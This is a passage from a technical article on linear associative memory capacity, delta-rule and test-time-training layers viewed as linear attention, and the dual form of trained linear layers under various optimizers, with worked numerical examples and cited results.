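Returning the exact value is a strict requirement, however. A language model often needs only the right item to score higher than the others. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, analyse this weaker criterion for $n$ pairs of random keys and targets in $d$ dimensions. For each key, they compare the matrix's output with all $n$ targets by dot product, and retrieval succeeds if the right target always has the highest score. They prove a sharp threshold at

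$$d^2 = 2\,n\log n .$$

For large $d$, a suitable matrix almost certainly exists if $d^2$ exceeds this value by any fixed proportion, and almost certainly does not exist if $d^2$ is below it.

A rough calculation explains the formula. The right target has a score of about 1, while the wrong ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above zero, or $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$. The threshold is where this equals 1, because a wrong target then scores about as high as the right one.

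For the plain sum of outer products, Barnfield and colleagues prove that a constant above 8 is enough in place of the 2. The same kind of estimate suggests why this sum needs a larger matrix. Its correct scores also vary, so the lowest of them is about as far below 1 as the highest wrong score is above 0. Both reach 1/2 when $d^2 = 8n\log n$.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently arrived at the threshold of 2 using a simplified model in which each key has its own set of competing targets. In their account, the best matrix outperforms the sum because it raises each correct score to just above the highest wrong scores, while the sum leaves the correct scores widely scattered.

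With $d=64$, the formulas give about 350 pairs for the best possible matrix and about 110 for the additive sum. These figures are rough because the theorems concern very large $d$. Giorlandino and colleagues found that capacity approaches the large-$d$ limit slowly as $d$ grows, and that the matrices they trained stored more pairs than the limit predicts. The best matrix also depends on all the pairs at once. A layer that writes one token at a time and never sees old tokens again cannot exceed that matrix's capacity and may not come close to it.

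A still looser criterion raises the capacity again. When $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, a matrix can't rank every correct target first, but it can keep many of them near the top. Barnfield and colleagues give a formula for the largest number of pairs at which nearly all targets still score above the average of their strongest competitors. If those competitors are the top tenth, the limit is about $0.25\,d^2$, or roughly 1,000 pairs for $d=64$. The capacity of one $64\times 64$ matrix can therefore be 64 pairs or many hundreds, depending on how accurate its output has to be.

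Random keys are a favourable case, because in many dimensions they are nearly orthogonal. Keys made from real inputs often resemble one another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two sources of crosstalk for additive memories with $N$ pairs and $R$ random features. If the values are random, the cosine between the value that the memory returns and the stored one is approximately

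$$\Big(1 + \frac{N-1}{R} + \sum_{j\ne i} K_{ij}^2\Big)^{-1/2},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity that the features approximate. More features reduce the term $(N-1)/R$, which is noise from the approximation. They do nothing to the sum, which measures how much the other keys truly resemble the one in the query.

If the keys do not overlap, one feature per pair gives a cosine of about 0.71, and a cosine of 0.95 takes about nine features per pair. But if the overlaps add up to 1, the cosine cannot exceed 0.71, however many features are used. The formula closely matched measurements on representations of photographs and medical scans, but it covers only queries that exactly match a stored key, and few queries in a language model do. This kind of approximation noise probably also explains why random features never reached zero error in the retrieval test.

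### The loss behind each write

A write rule can reduce crosstalk by adjusting each update for what the matrix already returns. The additive write makes no such adjustment. It is a gradient step on the inner-product loss $-v\cdot Wk$, which Zhang and colleagues point out in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* is linear in the matrix and has no finite minimum.

The squared error does have a minimum. For one pair it is

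$$\tfrac12\,\lVert Wk - v\rVert^2, \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad (Wk - v)\,k^\top .$$

This is the gradient of a linear layer from the background section, with the difference between output and target as $\delta$. One step of size $\beta_t$ gives the delta rule:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^\top .$$

The layer first reads the value the matrix returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between the new value and that one. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced this rule in 1960 to train simple networks. Schlag and colleagues used it as a write rule for linear attention and had the slow weights compute $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from each token.

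*One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) shows that the write multiplies the error for that key by $1-\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. The new value fully replaces the old one at $\beta_t = 1/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, and smaller steps replace it partly. If $\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$ is greater than 2, the error grows in size, which is one reason many delta-rule models scale their keys to length one.

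In the example, the matrix returns $(1.2, 3)$ for $k_3$ before the third write, so the error is $(1,0)-(1.2,3)=(-0.2,-3)$. A full-strength delta write gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.12 & -0.16 \\ -1.8 & -2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.88 & -0.16 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $k_3$ returns exactly $(1,0)$, but $k_1$ returns $(1.88, -0.8)$ instead of $(2,1)$, and $k_2$ returns $(-0.16, 0.6)$ instead of $(0,3)$. Both are further off than after the additive write, and the total squared error over the three pairs is 9.04. With $\beta=0.5$, the delta write produces the least-squares matrix given earlier, with an error of 4.52, because the first two keys here are orthogonal and of length one. A stronger write fits the newest pair better at the expense of older ones, so fitting each new pair perfectly does not make the best memory.

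Squared error can produce an additive memory, as the inner-product loss does. At $W=0$, the matrix returns zero for every key, so the gradient of the squared error summed over all pairs is $-\sum_t v_tk_t^\top$. As Song and Chen note, linear attention is therefore also one gradient step on squared error, taken from zero with all pairs at once. The two losses lead to different matrices only when the pairs are written one after another.

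The delta rule also has an attention form. If we write $u_t = \beta_t(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)$, the delta-rule matrix is $\sum_t u_tk_t^\top$, so the lemma applies with $u_t$ as the stored values. But each $u_t$ depends on every earlier pair, much as error signals in ordinary training depend on earlier steps, so the order of the pairs now matters even when the keys and values stay the same.

### What the delta rule improved

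The additive rule has particular trouble when the value paired with a key changes. In a second test by Schlag and colleagues, each sequence contained 40 key-value pairs drawn from 20 possible keys, so a key could appear several times with different values. The correct answer was the latest value. The feature map had 128 features, far more than 20 keys require, but the additive rule still failed. A layer with the delta rule learned the task.

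The delta rule also helped with ordinary text. Schlag and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of long Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. With a context of 384 words and about 90 million parameters, the additive rule scored 31.1 on the validation texts, the delta rule 29.7 and a softmax transformer 27.9.

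The difference became extreme when they carried the fast weights over from one stretch of text to the next. Transformer-XL, in the table below, is a softmax model that keeps a limited window of past tokens.

| Model | Numbers in its memory (millions) | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer, additive rule | 0.13 | Above 260 |
| Linear transformer, delta rule | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 | 65.7 |
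| Transformer-XL | 1.05 | 29.3 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 | 24.6 |

A perplexity above 260 means the additive model had broken down. It kept adding to a matrix without clearing it, and leaving out the normalizing division raised the perplexity to more than 1,600. For the same memory size, the delta rule did much better than softmax attention over a short window, but softmax attention did better when it had enough memory.

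These are small models from 2021, and later designs combine the delta rule with forgetting. Gated DeltaNet first shrinks the whole matrix by a factor that it computes from the current token, then applies a delta write. Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own factor. In Song and Chen's notation, adapted to the symbols used here, both have the form

$$\bar W_t = W_{t-1}D_t, \qquad W_t = \bar W_t + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - \bar W_tk_t\big)\,k_t^\top ,$$

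where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. Since $(u k^\top) D = u\,(Dk)^\top$, decay is the same as fading the entries of every stored key, and the matrix is still a sum of outer products. Wang and colleagues interpret this kind of forgetting as regression that gives recent pairs more weight.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), from NVIDIA, separates erasing from writing. The layer reads the old content with a gated copy of the key, $b_t\odot k_t$, and writes a gated copy of the value, $w_t\odot v_t$. It can therefore erase strongly while writing weakly, which a single $\beta_t$ does not allow.

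Large models now combine such layers with softmax attention. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses full softmax attention in a quarter of its layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and credits this arrangement to Kimi Linear (2025), which introduced Kimi Delta Attention. The 2025 QwenNext design also mixes Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention.

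The capacity results suggest a reason for mixing Gated DeltaNet layers with full-attention layers. *What Broke & Why* describes a Gated DeltaNet state that is a $128\times128$ matrix, which can return at most 128 freely chosen values exactly. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains far more key-value pairs than that, but the full-attention layers can still look up any of them.

### When the fast weights are a whole network

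The delta rule trains a one-layer network during inference, with keys as inputs and values as targets. Test-time training with key-value binding extends this to larger networks. A sequence layer contains an inner network $f$. For each token or group of tokens, the layer takes a gradient step that moves $f(k)$ towards $v$, and it outputs $f(q)$. The usual interpretation is that these steps store the key-value pairs in the inner network and the query retrieves them. On that view, deeper inner networks and better optimizers should improve the memory.

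Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute this interpretation with a theorem and a set of experiments. The theorem concerns inner networks whose last layer is linear and has no bias:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x;\Theta),$$

where $\phi$ stands for all the hidden layers and $\Theta$ for their weights. The last layer receives $\phi(k)$ as its input, so one gradient step adds the outer product of an error signal and that input. Let $\phi_i$ be the hidden layers as they are at step $i$, and let $g_i$ be the error signal at the network's output. After steps $0$ to $t$, the output for a query is

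$$o_t = W_0\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{t} g_i\,\big(\phi_i(k_i)\cdot\phi_{t+1}(q_t)\big).$$

This is unnormalized linear attention with an extra starting matrix $W_0$. The keys are $\phi_i(k_i)$, the values are $g_i$ and the query is $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$. A version of the theorem covers momentum, an optimizer technique that repeats part of each gradient in later steps. Momentum changes only the weight on each stored value.

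Liu and colleagues experimented with two existing designs, LaCT and ViTTT. They used versions of LaCT for text and for rendering a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT for classifying images. The table gives their results. Lower perplexity, higher image quality (in decibels) and higher accuracy are better.

| Change to the model | Text perplexity | Quality of new views (dB) | Image accuracy (%) |
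|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent in place of descent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Steps change only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Reduced to plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

### The four anomalies

Liu and colleagues made the gradient-ascent models by reversing the direction of every inner step, so that each step increased the inner loss, and retraining from scratch. Performance stayed nearly the same on all three tasks, and perplexity improved slightly. If the purpose of the steps were to fit values to keys, the reversal should have seriously damaged performance.

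Their explanation is that ascent only changes the sign of the stored values, and the trained weights around the inner network can compensate for it. That explanation also weakens the result as evidence against memory, because the negated values carry as much information as the originals. LaCT and ViTTT both use an inner-product loss, $-v\cdot f(k)$. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses every gradient of this loss, in the hidden layers as well as the last one, so ascent with $v$ is the same computation as descent with $-v$.

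A design with a squared-error loss would be a more informative test. In such a design, an ascent step multiplies the error for the current key by $1+\beta\lVert k\rVert^2$, so a full-strength step with a key of length one doubles the error. Changing the sign of the values cannot compensate, because the step also amplifies the old content that a delta write would remove.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took trained models and increased the number of inner steps at inference. The inner loss fell, but performance on text and on new views steadily worsened. They attribute this to the rest of the network having learned to work with a different number of steps.

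The result counts against the assumption that a lower inner loss means a better memory, but the inner-product loss is a poor measure of memory anyway. In the linear case, writing every pair ten times multiplies the matrix by ten. In the example, this lowers the loss but doesn't change the ratio of wanted value to crosstalk. Even with squared error, the three-pair example did worse overall when the last write fitted its own pair perfectly.

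Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained LaCT model and found that they occupied clearly different regions. They argue that a network fitted on keys cannot be a reliable store for queries that look so different. This does not follow for a linear memory, because multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix $A$ and all queries by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product $k\cdot q$, and so every output, unchanged, but can make the keys and queries look completely different from each other. The argument is stronger for an inner network with nonlinear hidden layers, whose behaviour far from its training inputs is hard to predict.

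The last anomaly is the hardest to reconcile with retrieval. When Liu and colleagues used each token's key in place of its query, perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.18, and the other two tasks barely changed. These models evidently did not need a separate query, the vector that should specify what to retrieve. Some retrieval by similarity remains possible, because a layer that reads with keys can still find earlier tokens whose keys resemble the current token's.

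One possible reason is that the text model could also retrieve information through softmax attention. Every LaCT layer applies this attention over a window of recent tokens, according to *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026). If it handles most of the precise look-ups, average perplexity may depend little on how well the fast weights retrieve.

### Whether "linear attention" still fits

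The unrolled formula is exact, but it is a looser kind of linear attention than the one in the previous section, which used the same fixed feature map for keys and queries. Each key now passes through the hidden layers as they were when it arrived, while the query passes through them as they are after all the steps. Some of the information from the prompt is therefore in $\Theta$, as part of the query's feature map, rather than in the sum of stored pairs. Two prompts could produce the same last-layer matrix $W$ and still give different outputs for the same query.

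The theorem also assumes so little that it applies to any network with a bias-free linear output layer trained by gradient descent one example at a time, including an ordinary image classifier. Few people would call such a classifier a linear-attention model, so we cannot determine from the formula alone what an inner network does with its input.

Linear attention can process many tokens in parallel because its writes add up. Liu and colleagues obtained a parallel version of LaCT, which ran the layer up to four times as fast, but only after they froze the hidden layers and removed a step that rescales the weights after each update. The description of the layer as linear attention therefore fits closely only when the last layer alone changes. Updating the hidden layers too removes the parallel processing that was one of the main properties that made linear attention useful.

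Updating the hidden layers seems to matter little for these models. Updating only the last layer gave the best score on all three tasks. Reducing the model to plain linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80, 0.37 above the original model and 0.87 above the best variant. Most of that increase came from removing gradient orthogonalization, which evens out the strength of a gradient matrix in its different directions before the write. The more elaborate inner networks gained very little over a matrix of stored pairs. Liu and colleagues expect the same of related designs such as Titans and Atlas, but did not test them.

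### Why the retrieval tests still stand

By the lemma, linear attention is a matrix that stores key-value pairs and returns each value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. It is therefore a form of storage and retrieval, although Liu and colleagues present it as an alternative. Their experiments suggest a narrower claim, that in these models a better fit to the inner loss is not what makes the layer useful.

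The evidence also comes from different measurements. Schlag and colleagues trained layers on recall tasks and found that the layers failed at the sizes predicted from the number of features. Perplexity, image quality and classification accuracy are averages over tasks in which exact recall may matter only occasionally. A layer can be able to retrieve even if a particular model makes little use of that ability.

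Song and Chen studied individual associations in language models with 340 million parameters. Delta-rule layers usually blend each token with its neighbours before the write. Song and Chen replaced this blending with attention over four tokens, so that one important token could contribute to several successive writes. Neighbouring key-value pairs became more similar, and the models did better on several benchmarks. By altering a single token's contribution, the researchers found cases in which that token had helped successive writes reduce the error for the same earlier pair. The memory interpretation predicts this behaviour, but the evidence comes from selected cases in one modified design.

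Zhao and Jones report the clearest retrieval by weights written during inference, though their layer is not linear attention because it combines memory slots with a softmax. The layer has 262,144 slots, reads only the best eight for each token and updates those eight with gradient steps on squared error. Zhao and Jones hid five facts, each a four-character key with a six-digit number, in long texts and asked for one of the numbers. Models without full attention often had an accuracy below 10% after one pass through the text. A second pass raised it above 50% in many cases, and further passes raised it above 70%. The models had trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens but could retrieve facts from texts of 128,000 tokens.

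Additional writing improved retrieval in Zhao and Jones's experiments, whereas additional inner steps made LaCT worse. The two results are compatible because Zhao and Jones used a loss with a minimum and measured recall directly. They also found that the surrounding network affects whether a model uses its memory. In models with full attention, the gate that controls the memory's contribution stayed close to zero. When they limited attention to 512 tokens for most of training, the models relied more on the written weights.

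## A trained linear layer as attention over its training examples

When a linear layer trains on squared error, each gradient step is a delta-rule write to its slow weights. The trained weight matrix is therefore the initial weights plus a sum of outer products. The lemma applies to that sum, with the training inputs as keys.

### From gradient steps to stored pairs

Number the inputs that reach the layer during training $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $e_t$ be the error signal for $x_t$. Under plain gradient descent, each input adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the matrix. Starting from the initial weights $W_0$, the updates add up to

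$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top .$$

Applying this matrix to a test input $q$ and using the lemma on the sum gives

$$Wq = W_0\,q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t\cdot q).$$

The left side is the primal form of the layer and the right side is its dual form. In the dual form, the layer takes the dot product of the test input with each training input, multiplies the corresponding error signal by it, and adds up the results. The equality is exact for any loss function and at any point in training. The rest of the network can be nonlinear, since it affects only which vectors $x_t$ and $e_t$ enter the sum. A bias can be included by appending a constant 1 to each input. This raises every attention weight by 1, so the trained bias is its initial value plus the sum of all the error signals.

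The result is much older than deep learning. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of their dot product with a single weight vector. After a mistake, training adds the input to the weight vector or subtracts it. The trained vector is therefore a signed sum of training inputs, and its dot product with a new input is a signed sum of the training inputs' dot products with that input. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the perceptron is a special case of their method, which builds a classifier as a sum of functions attached to training examples.

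Irie and colleagues extended this to matrix layers inside deep networks, and they say that none of the mathematics is new. In their conference slides, they call the result the matrix version of the 1964 duality. In a matrix layer, each value is a vector with one number per output. Each row of $W$ uses its own number from each value, but all the rows share the same keys and attention weights.

The values in this memory are errors. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes linear layers as memorizing error patterns from training, and *Nested Learning* (2025) treats the same training process as a "surprise-based memory". If the network already gets an example right, the example adds a pair whose value is close to zero, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the output even when a test input closely resembles the example.

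### What counts as one pair

A training example usually adds many pairs, because an input adds one each time it passes through the layer and contributes to the loss. $T$ is therefore the batch size times the number of updates. Irie and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 3,000 updates on batches of 128 images, which gave 384,000 pairs per layer from a dataset of 60,000 images. In a transformer, each token position adds a pair every time the text appears in training.

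Each visit to the same example gives a different pair, because the error signal changes as the weights change. In the first layer of an image classifier, the key is the image, which stays the same, so we could merge the pairs by adding their error signals. In later layers, the key is the output of the earlier layers at that step, so it changes too.

At test time, the final versions of the earlier layers produce the query, but older versions of those layers produced the keys. A small dot product may therefore mean that the test input and the training example have little in common, or only that the network has changed how it represents such inputs since the key was stored.

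As in linear attention, the order of the pairs affects the output only by changing the vectors. The layer processes all inputs in a batch with the same weights, so their error signals do not depend on one another's updates.

Irie and colleagues also point out that, in this view, a self-attention layer retrieves information twice. The projections that make queries, keys and values are trained linear layers, so each one attends over the training data. Softmax attention then retrieves from the vectors these projections produce for the tokens in the prompt.

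### Deleting a pair and retraining without it

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights that start at zero. It is trained on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. The first example has input $(1,0)$ and target 2. The layer returns 0, so the error signal is $0.5\times(2-0)=1$, and the weights become $(1,0)$. The second example has input $(1,1)$ and target 3. The layer now returns 1, so the error signal is $0.5\times(3-1)=1$, and the weights end at $(2,1)$.

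For the test input $(1,2)$, the weights give $2\cdot1+1\cdot2=4$. In the dual form, the test input has a dot product of 1 with $(1,0)$ and of 3 with $(1,1)$. Both error signals are 1, so the output is $1+3=4$.

Deleting the first example's term lowers the output from 4 to 3, but training the layer again without that example raises it to 4.5. We therefore can't conclude that the example is responsible for 1 of the 4. When we retrain, the input $(1,1)$ arrives while the weights are still zero, so its error signal is now $0.5\times3=1.5$ and the weights end at $(1.5,1.5)$.

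The two answers differ because the first example also changed the error signal of the second. It had already moved the output for $(1,1)$ from 0 to 1, which left a smaller error to correct. Its full effect on the test output is

$$e_1(x_1\cdot q)-\eta\,e_1(x_1\cdot x_2)(x_2\cdot q) = 1 - 0.5\cdot1\cdot3 = -0.5 .$$

If training continues with one example per step, the same reasoning gives the effect of the first example as

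$$e_1\,x_1^\top(I-\eta x_2x_2^\top)(I-\eta x_3x_3^\top)\cdots(I-\eta x_Tx_T^\top)\,q ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Later examples with overlapping inputs alter the effect of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is orthogonal to all of them, deletion and retraining agree. The formula holds only for a single linear layer with squared error. In a deep network, leaving out an example also changes the later keys, and no comparably short expression exists.

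This difference arises in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposes logging the updates from batches that contain sensitive data and subtracting those updates on request. The paper acknowledges that training on three batches and then subtracting the second batch's update does not produce the same model as training on only the first and third, because the third batch's update would have been different without the second. According to the paper, the method should do little damage to the rest of the model as long as it undoes only a few batches.

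*Unrolling SGD* (2021) takes retraining without the deleted data as the standard for exact unlearning, and measures how far the edited weights are from the retrained ones. In the small example, deletion brings the weights no closer to the retrained $(1.5,1.5)$, since the original $(2,1)$ and the edited $(1,1)$ are both about 0.71 away. The edited layer's test output is further off than the original's.

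Privacy tests do not reliably detect the problem. *Unrolling SGD* applied the amnesiac method to image classifiers in 27 training set-ups and scored how confidently an attacker could tell that an example the method was meant to remove had been in the training data. The correlation between this score and the distance from the retrained weights was $-0.02$ on one dataset and $-0.29$ on the other.

### Other lists that give the same layer

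Irie and colleagues note that the decomposition is not unique, and prefer theirs because it connects test inputs directly to training examples. But other lists do that as well. With squared error, we can use the targets as values in place of the error signals. If $y_t$ is the target for $x_t$, each step is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(I-\eta x_tx_t^\top)+\eta\,y_tx_t^\top .$$

Starting from zero, the two examples give

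$$W = \eta\,y_1\,x_1^\top(I-\eta x_2x_2^\top)+\eta\,y_2\,x_2^\top .$$

The first term is $(0.5,-0.5)$ and the second is $(1.5,1.5)$. They add up to the same weights $(2,1)$, but the shares of the test output are now quite different.

| Training example | Share with error signals as values | Share with targets as values | Drop in output after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $(1,0)$ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
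| Input $(1,1)$ | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Both lists reproduce the output exactly, but the first example raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Each list matches the effect found by retraining for one of the two examples. No exact list could match both, because its shares must add up to 4 and the effects found by retraining add up to 2.5.

The shares are ambiguous even if we keep the keys as they are. Suppose we add a third example with the input $(2,1)$ and the target 5. The trained layer already returns 5, so the error signal is zero and the weights do not change. But $(2,1)$ is the sum of the other two inputs, so giving the third example the value 1 and the other two the value 0 produces the same matrix. Those values would attribute the whole output to an example that did not change the weights.

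*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) proves the general version of this for a single output. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of $N$ training inputs. Adding any vector $v$ with $Kv=0$ to the examples' values leaves the function unchanged. When the similarity is a dot product and the inputs have $d$ entries, $K$ has rank at most $d$, so there are at least $N-d$ independent ways to change the values without changing the function. A layer in a language model has trillions of training inputs with only thousands of entries each, so there are almost as many independent changes as inputs.

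Tsai and colleagues settle on one set of values by using the errors of a model at the end of training. Suppose training reaches the minimum of the average loss over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights. The gradient is zero there, which gives

$$W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,x_i^\top ,$$

with each $\delta_i$ measured on the finished model. This list has only one pair per example and needs no record of training. However, it is exact only at the minimum, and language-model training normally stops before reaching one. The list of Irie and colleagues is exact at every step, and its values are the writes that training made.

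### Weight decay, momentum and forgetting

Irie and colleagues remark that the dual form forgets nothing. Every pair remains in the list, so the only limit on what the layer can remember is how well it retrieves. But the list exists only if someone records it, and the matrix alone keeps much less. If one example adds $e x^\top$ to the matrix and a later one adds $-e x^\top$, the two updates cancel and leave no trace in the matrix, although the list still contains both pairs.

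Irie and colleagues derive the dual form for plain gradient descent, whereas language models use optimizers that modify each update. Unrolling those updates in the same way shows what happens to the stored pairs. The simplest change is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing:

$$W_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,W_{t-1}+e_tx_t^\top .$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Unrolling this gives

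$$Wq=c_0W_0\,q+\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\,e_t\,(x_t\cdot q),\qquad c_t=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s\lambda).$$

This is still attention over training inputs, but older pairs now count for less. Linear-attention models with decay downweight old tokens in the same way.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, in which old updates fade exponentially. The average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the weight decay $\lambda$ is typically 0.1 in language-model training. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ of 0.002, the average then covers roughly 5,000 steps. A pair keeps about 37% of its weight after 5,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 50,000. In practice the learning rate falls towards the end of training, which shrinks the new error signals and slows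 the decay of older ones, so the pairs count more evenly.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) calculates the same product for large training runs. For the open model OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training decay to practically nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the same happens to the first 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. According to the paper, early data can still affect the final model after its own updates have faded, because it influenced every later step, which is also why deletion differs from retraining.

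In an experiment in the same paper, forgetting was faster than the discount alone would predict. A language model with 124 million parameters was trained on benchmark questions partway through its run, then on fresh text. At first it did better on those questions than on comparable unseen ones, but this advantage was gone after about 12 billion more tokens. The advantage disappeared sooner with stronger weight decay, but it also faded without any, and at every setting it faded faster than the product $c_t$.

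The dual form can account for this, because later pairs with overlapping keys can cancel an old pair that still has most of its weight. This explanation also fits another result. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, its advantage on the benchmark questions levelled off without disappearing. Repeated text soon produces small error signals and few new keys, so it should interfere less. The paper did not measure keys or error signals, so this explanation is a conjecture.

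Momentum affects the list much less. With a momentum setting of $\mu$, a pair enters the matrix first at full strength, then again at $\mu$, $\mu^2$ and so on. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the total is

$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-\mu^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\mu}\;e_tx_t^\top .$$

With $\mu=0.9$, the last pair has a factor of 1, the one before it 1.9, and nearly all the others almost exactly 10. Momentum therefore acts like a larger learning rate, with slightly less weight on the last few dozen steps. *Nested Learning* interprets the running sum of gradients as a second memory, which stores recent gradients before they reach the weights.

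*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) gives evidence for this difference between weight decay and momentum. It tests finished language models on the data from each stage of their training and finds that the timescale of weight decay affects the results far more than the timescales of momentum do.

### Adam and Muon

Adam, which in its AdamW version is the main optimizer for training language models, does more than rescale whole pairs. It keeps a running average $v_{ij}$ of the squared gradient for each weight, and divides that weight's update by $\sqrt{v_{ij}}$ plus a small constant. Write $s_{t,ij}$ for this divisor at step $t$. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, output $i$ of the layer is

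$$(Wq)_i=(W_0q)_i+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_{t,i}\Big(\sum_j\frac{x_{t,j}\,q_j}{s_{t,ij}}\Big).$$

The bracket replaces the dot product $x_t\cdot q$. It depends on $i$, so each output coordinate has its own measure of similarity, and the same pair can count strongly for one coordinate and weakly for another.

As an illustration, take a pair with $e=(1,1)$ and $x=(1,1)$, and let the divisors be 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere:

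$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix is an outer product and has rank one, but the right matrix has rank two, so no single key and value can produce it. For the query $(1,0)$, the pair now has an attention weight of 1 in the first output and 0.5 in the second. The result of the division would still be an outer product only if every divisor were a product $a_ib_j$ of a row factor and a column factor.

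A theorem about whole networks in *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) confirms this form. The theorem gives the output of a model trained with AdamW as an exact sum over training examples, steps and parameters. The formula includes Adam's division and momentum, and compares gradients for the training example with gradients for the test input along the path the weights took. For one linear layer with a fixed input, the gradient of output $i$ with respect to $W_{ij}$ is always $q_j$. Substituting this into the theorem gives the expression above, with momentum and weight decay included.

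In practice, the test gradients have to be averaged at a finite number of points along each step. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small trained networks. With 10 points, it matched only 74.8% of the decisions of a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The layer-by-layer dual form avoids this averaging, but it does not explain how training shaped the earlier layers that produced the query.

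Eichin and colleagues also treat weight decay differently. They leave every pair at full strength and subtract the total effect of the decay as a separate term. Their sum and the discounted one are both exact, so whether an old pair has faded depends partly on which sum we use.

Irie and colleagues observe that if a test input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and the layer returns only $W_0q$, as if it had never been trained. This is true under plain gradient descent, but not in general under Adam. In the example above, the query $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to the training input $(1,1)$, but Adam's update still changes the output by $(0.5,-0.5)$. Few queries to a large model meet the orthogonality condition anyway, because its training inputs almost certainly span the whole space. The condition can still hold for part of a layer. If a neuron in the middle of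 a feed-forward layer outputs zero throughout training, its column in the next matrix keeps its initial values under plain gradient descent, though weight decay would shrink them towards zero.

Muon, a newer optimizer, preserves more of the attention form. It collects gradients with momentum into a matrix $B$, then gives all its independent directions the same strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as $B(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$. The second factor, $P=(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$, acts only on the keys. It changes each outer product $e_tx_t^\top$ inside $B$ to $e_t(Px_t)^\top$, so the attention weight becomes $x_t^\top P q$. Every output coordinate shares this weight, and a query orthogonal to all training inputs still gets a weight of zero. But $P$ depends on the other examples in recent batches, so the similarity between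 two inputs also depends on those examples.

Wang and colleagues suspected that Muon helps most where a model stores associations. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters and switched the optimizer for individual matrices from Adam to Muon. They compared the results by validation loss, where lower is better.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
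| None (all Adam) | 3.924 |
| Query and key projections | 3.893 |
| Value and output projections | 3.764 |
| Value and output projections and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 |

The query and key projections have as many parameters as the value and output projections but gained much less from Muon, so the number of parameters does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that common facts dominate the summed gradient, and that Muon helps the model learn rare facts by making the gradient's size more even across directions. When some facts were much more frequent than others, both optimizers learned the common ones, but Muon did better on the rare ones. These results fit the idea that the matrices store associations as outer products, though the loss figures alone would also fit other explanations.

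### What it would cost to store the list

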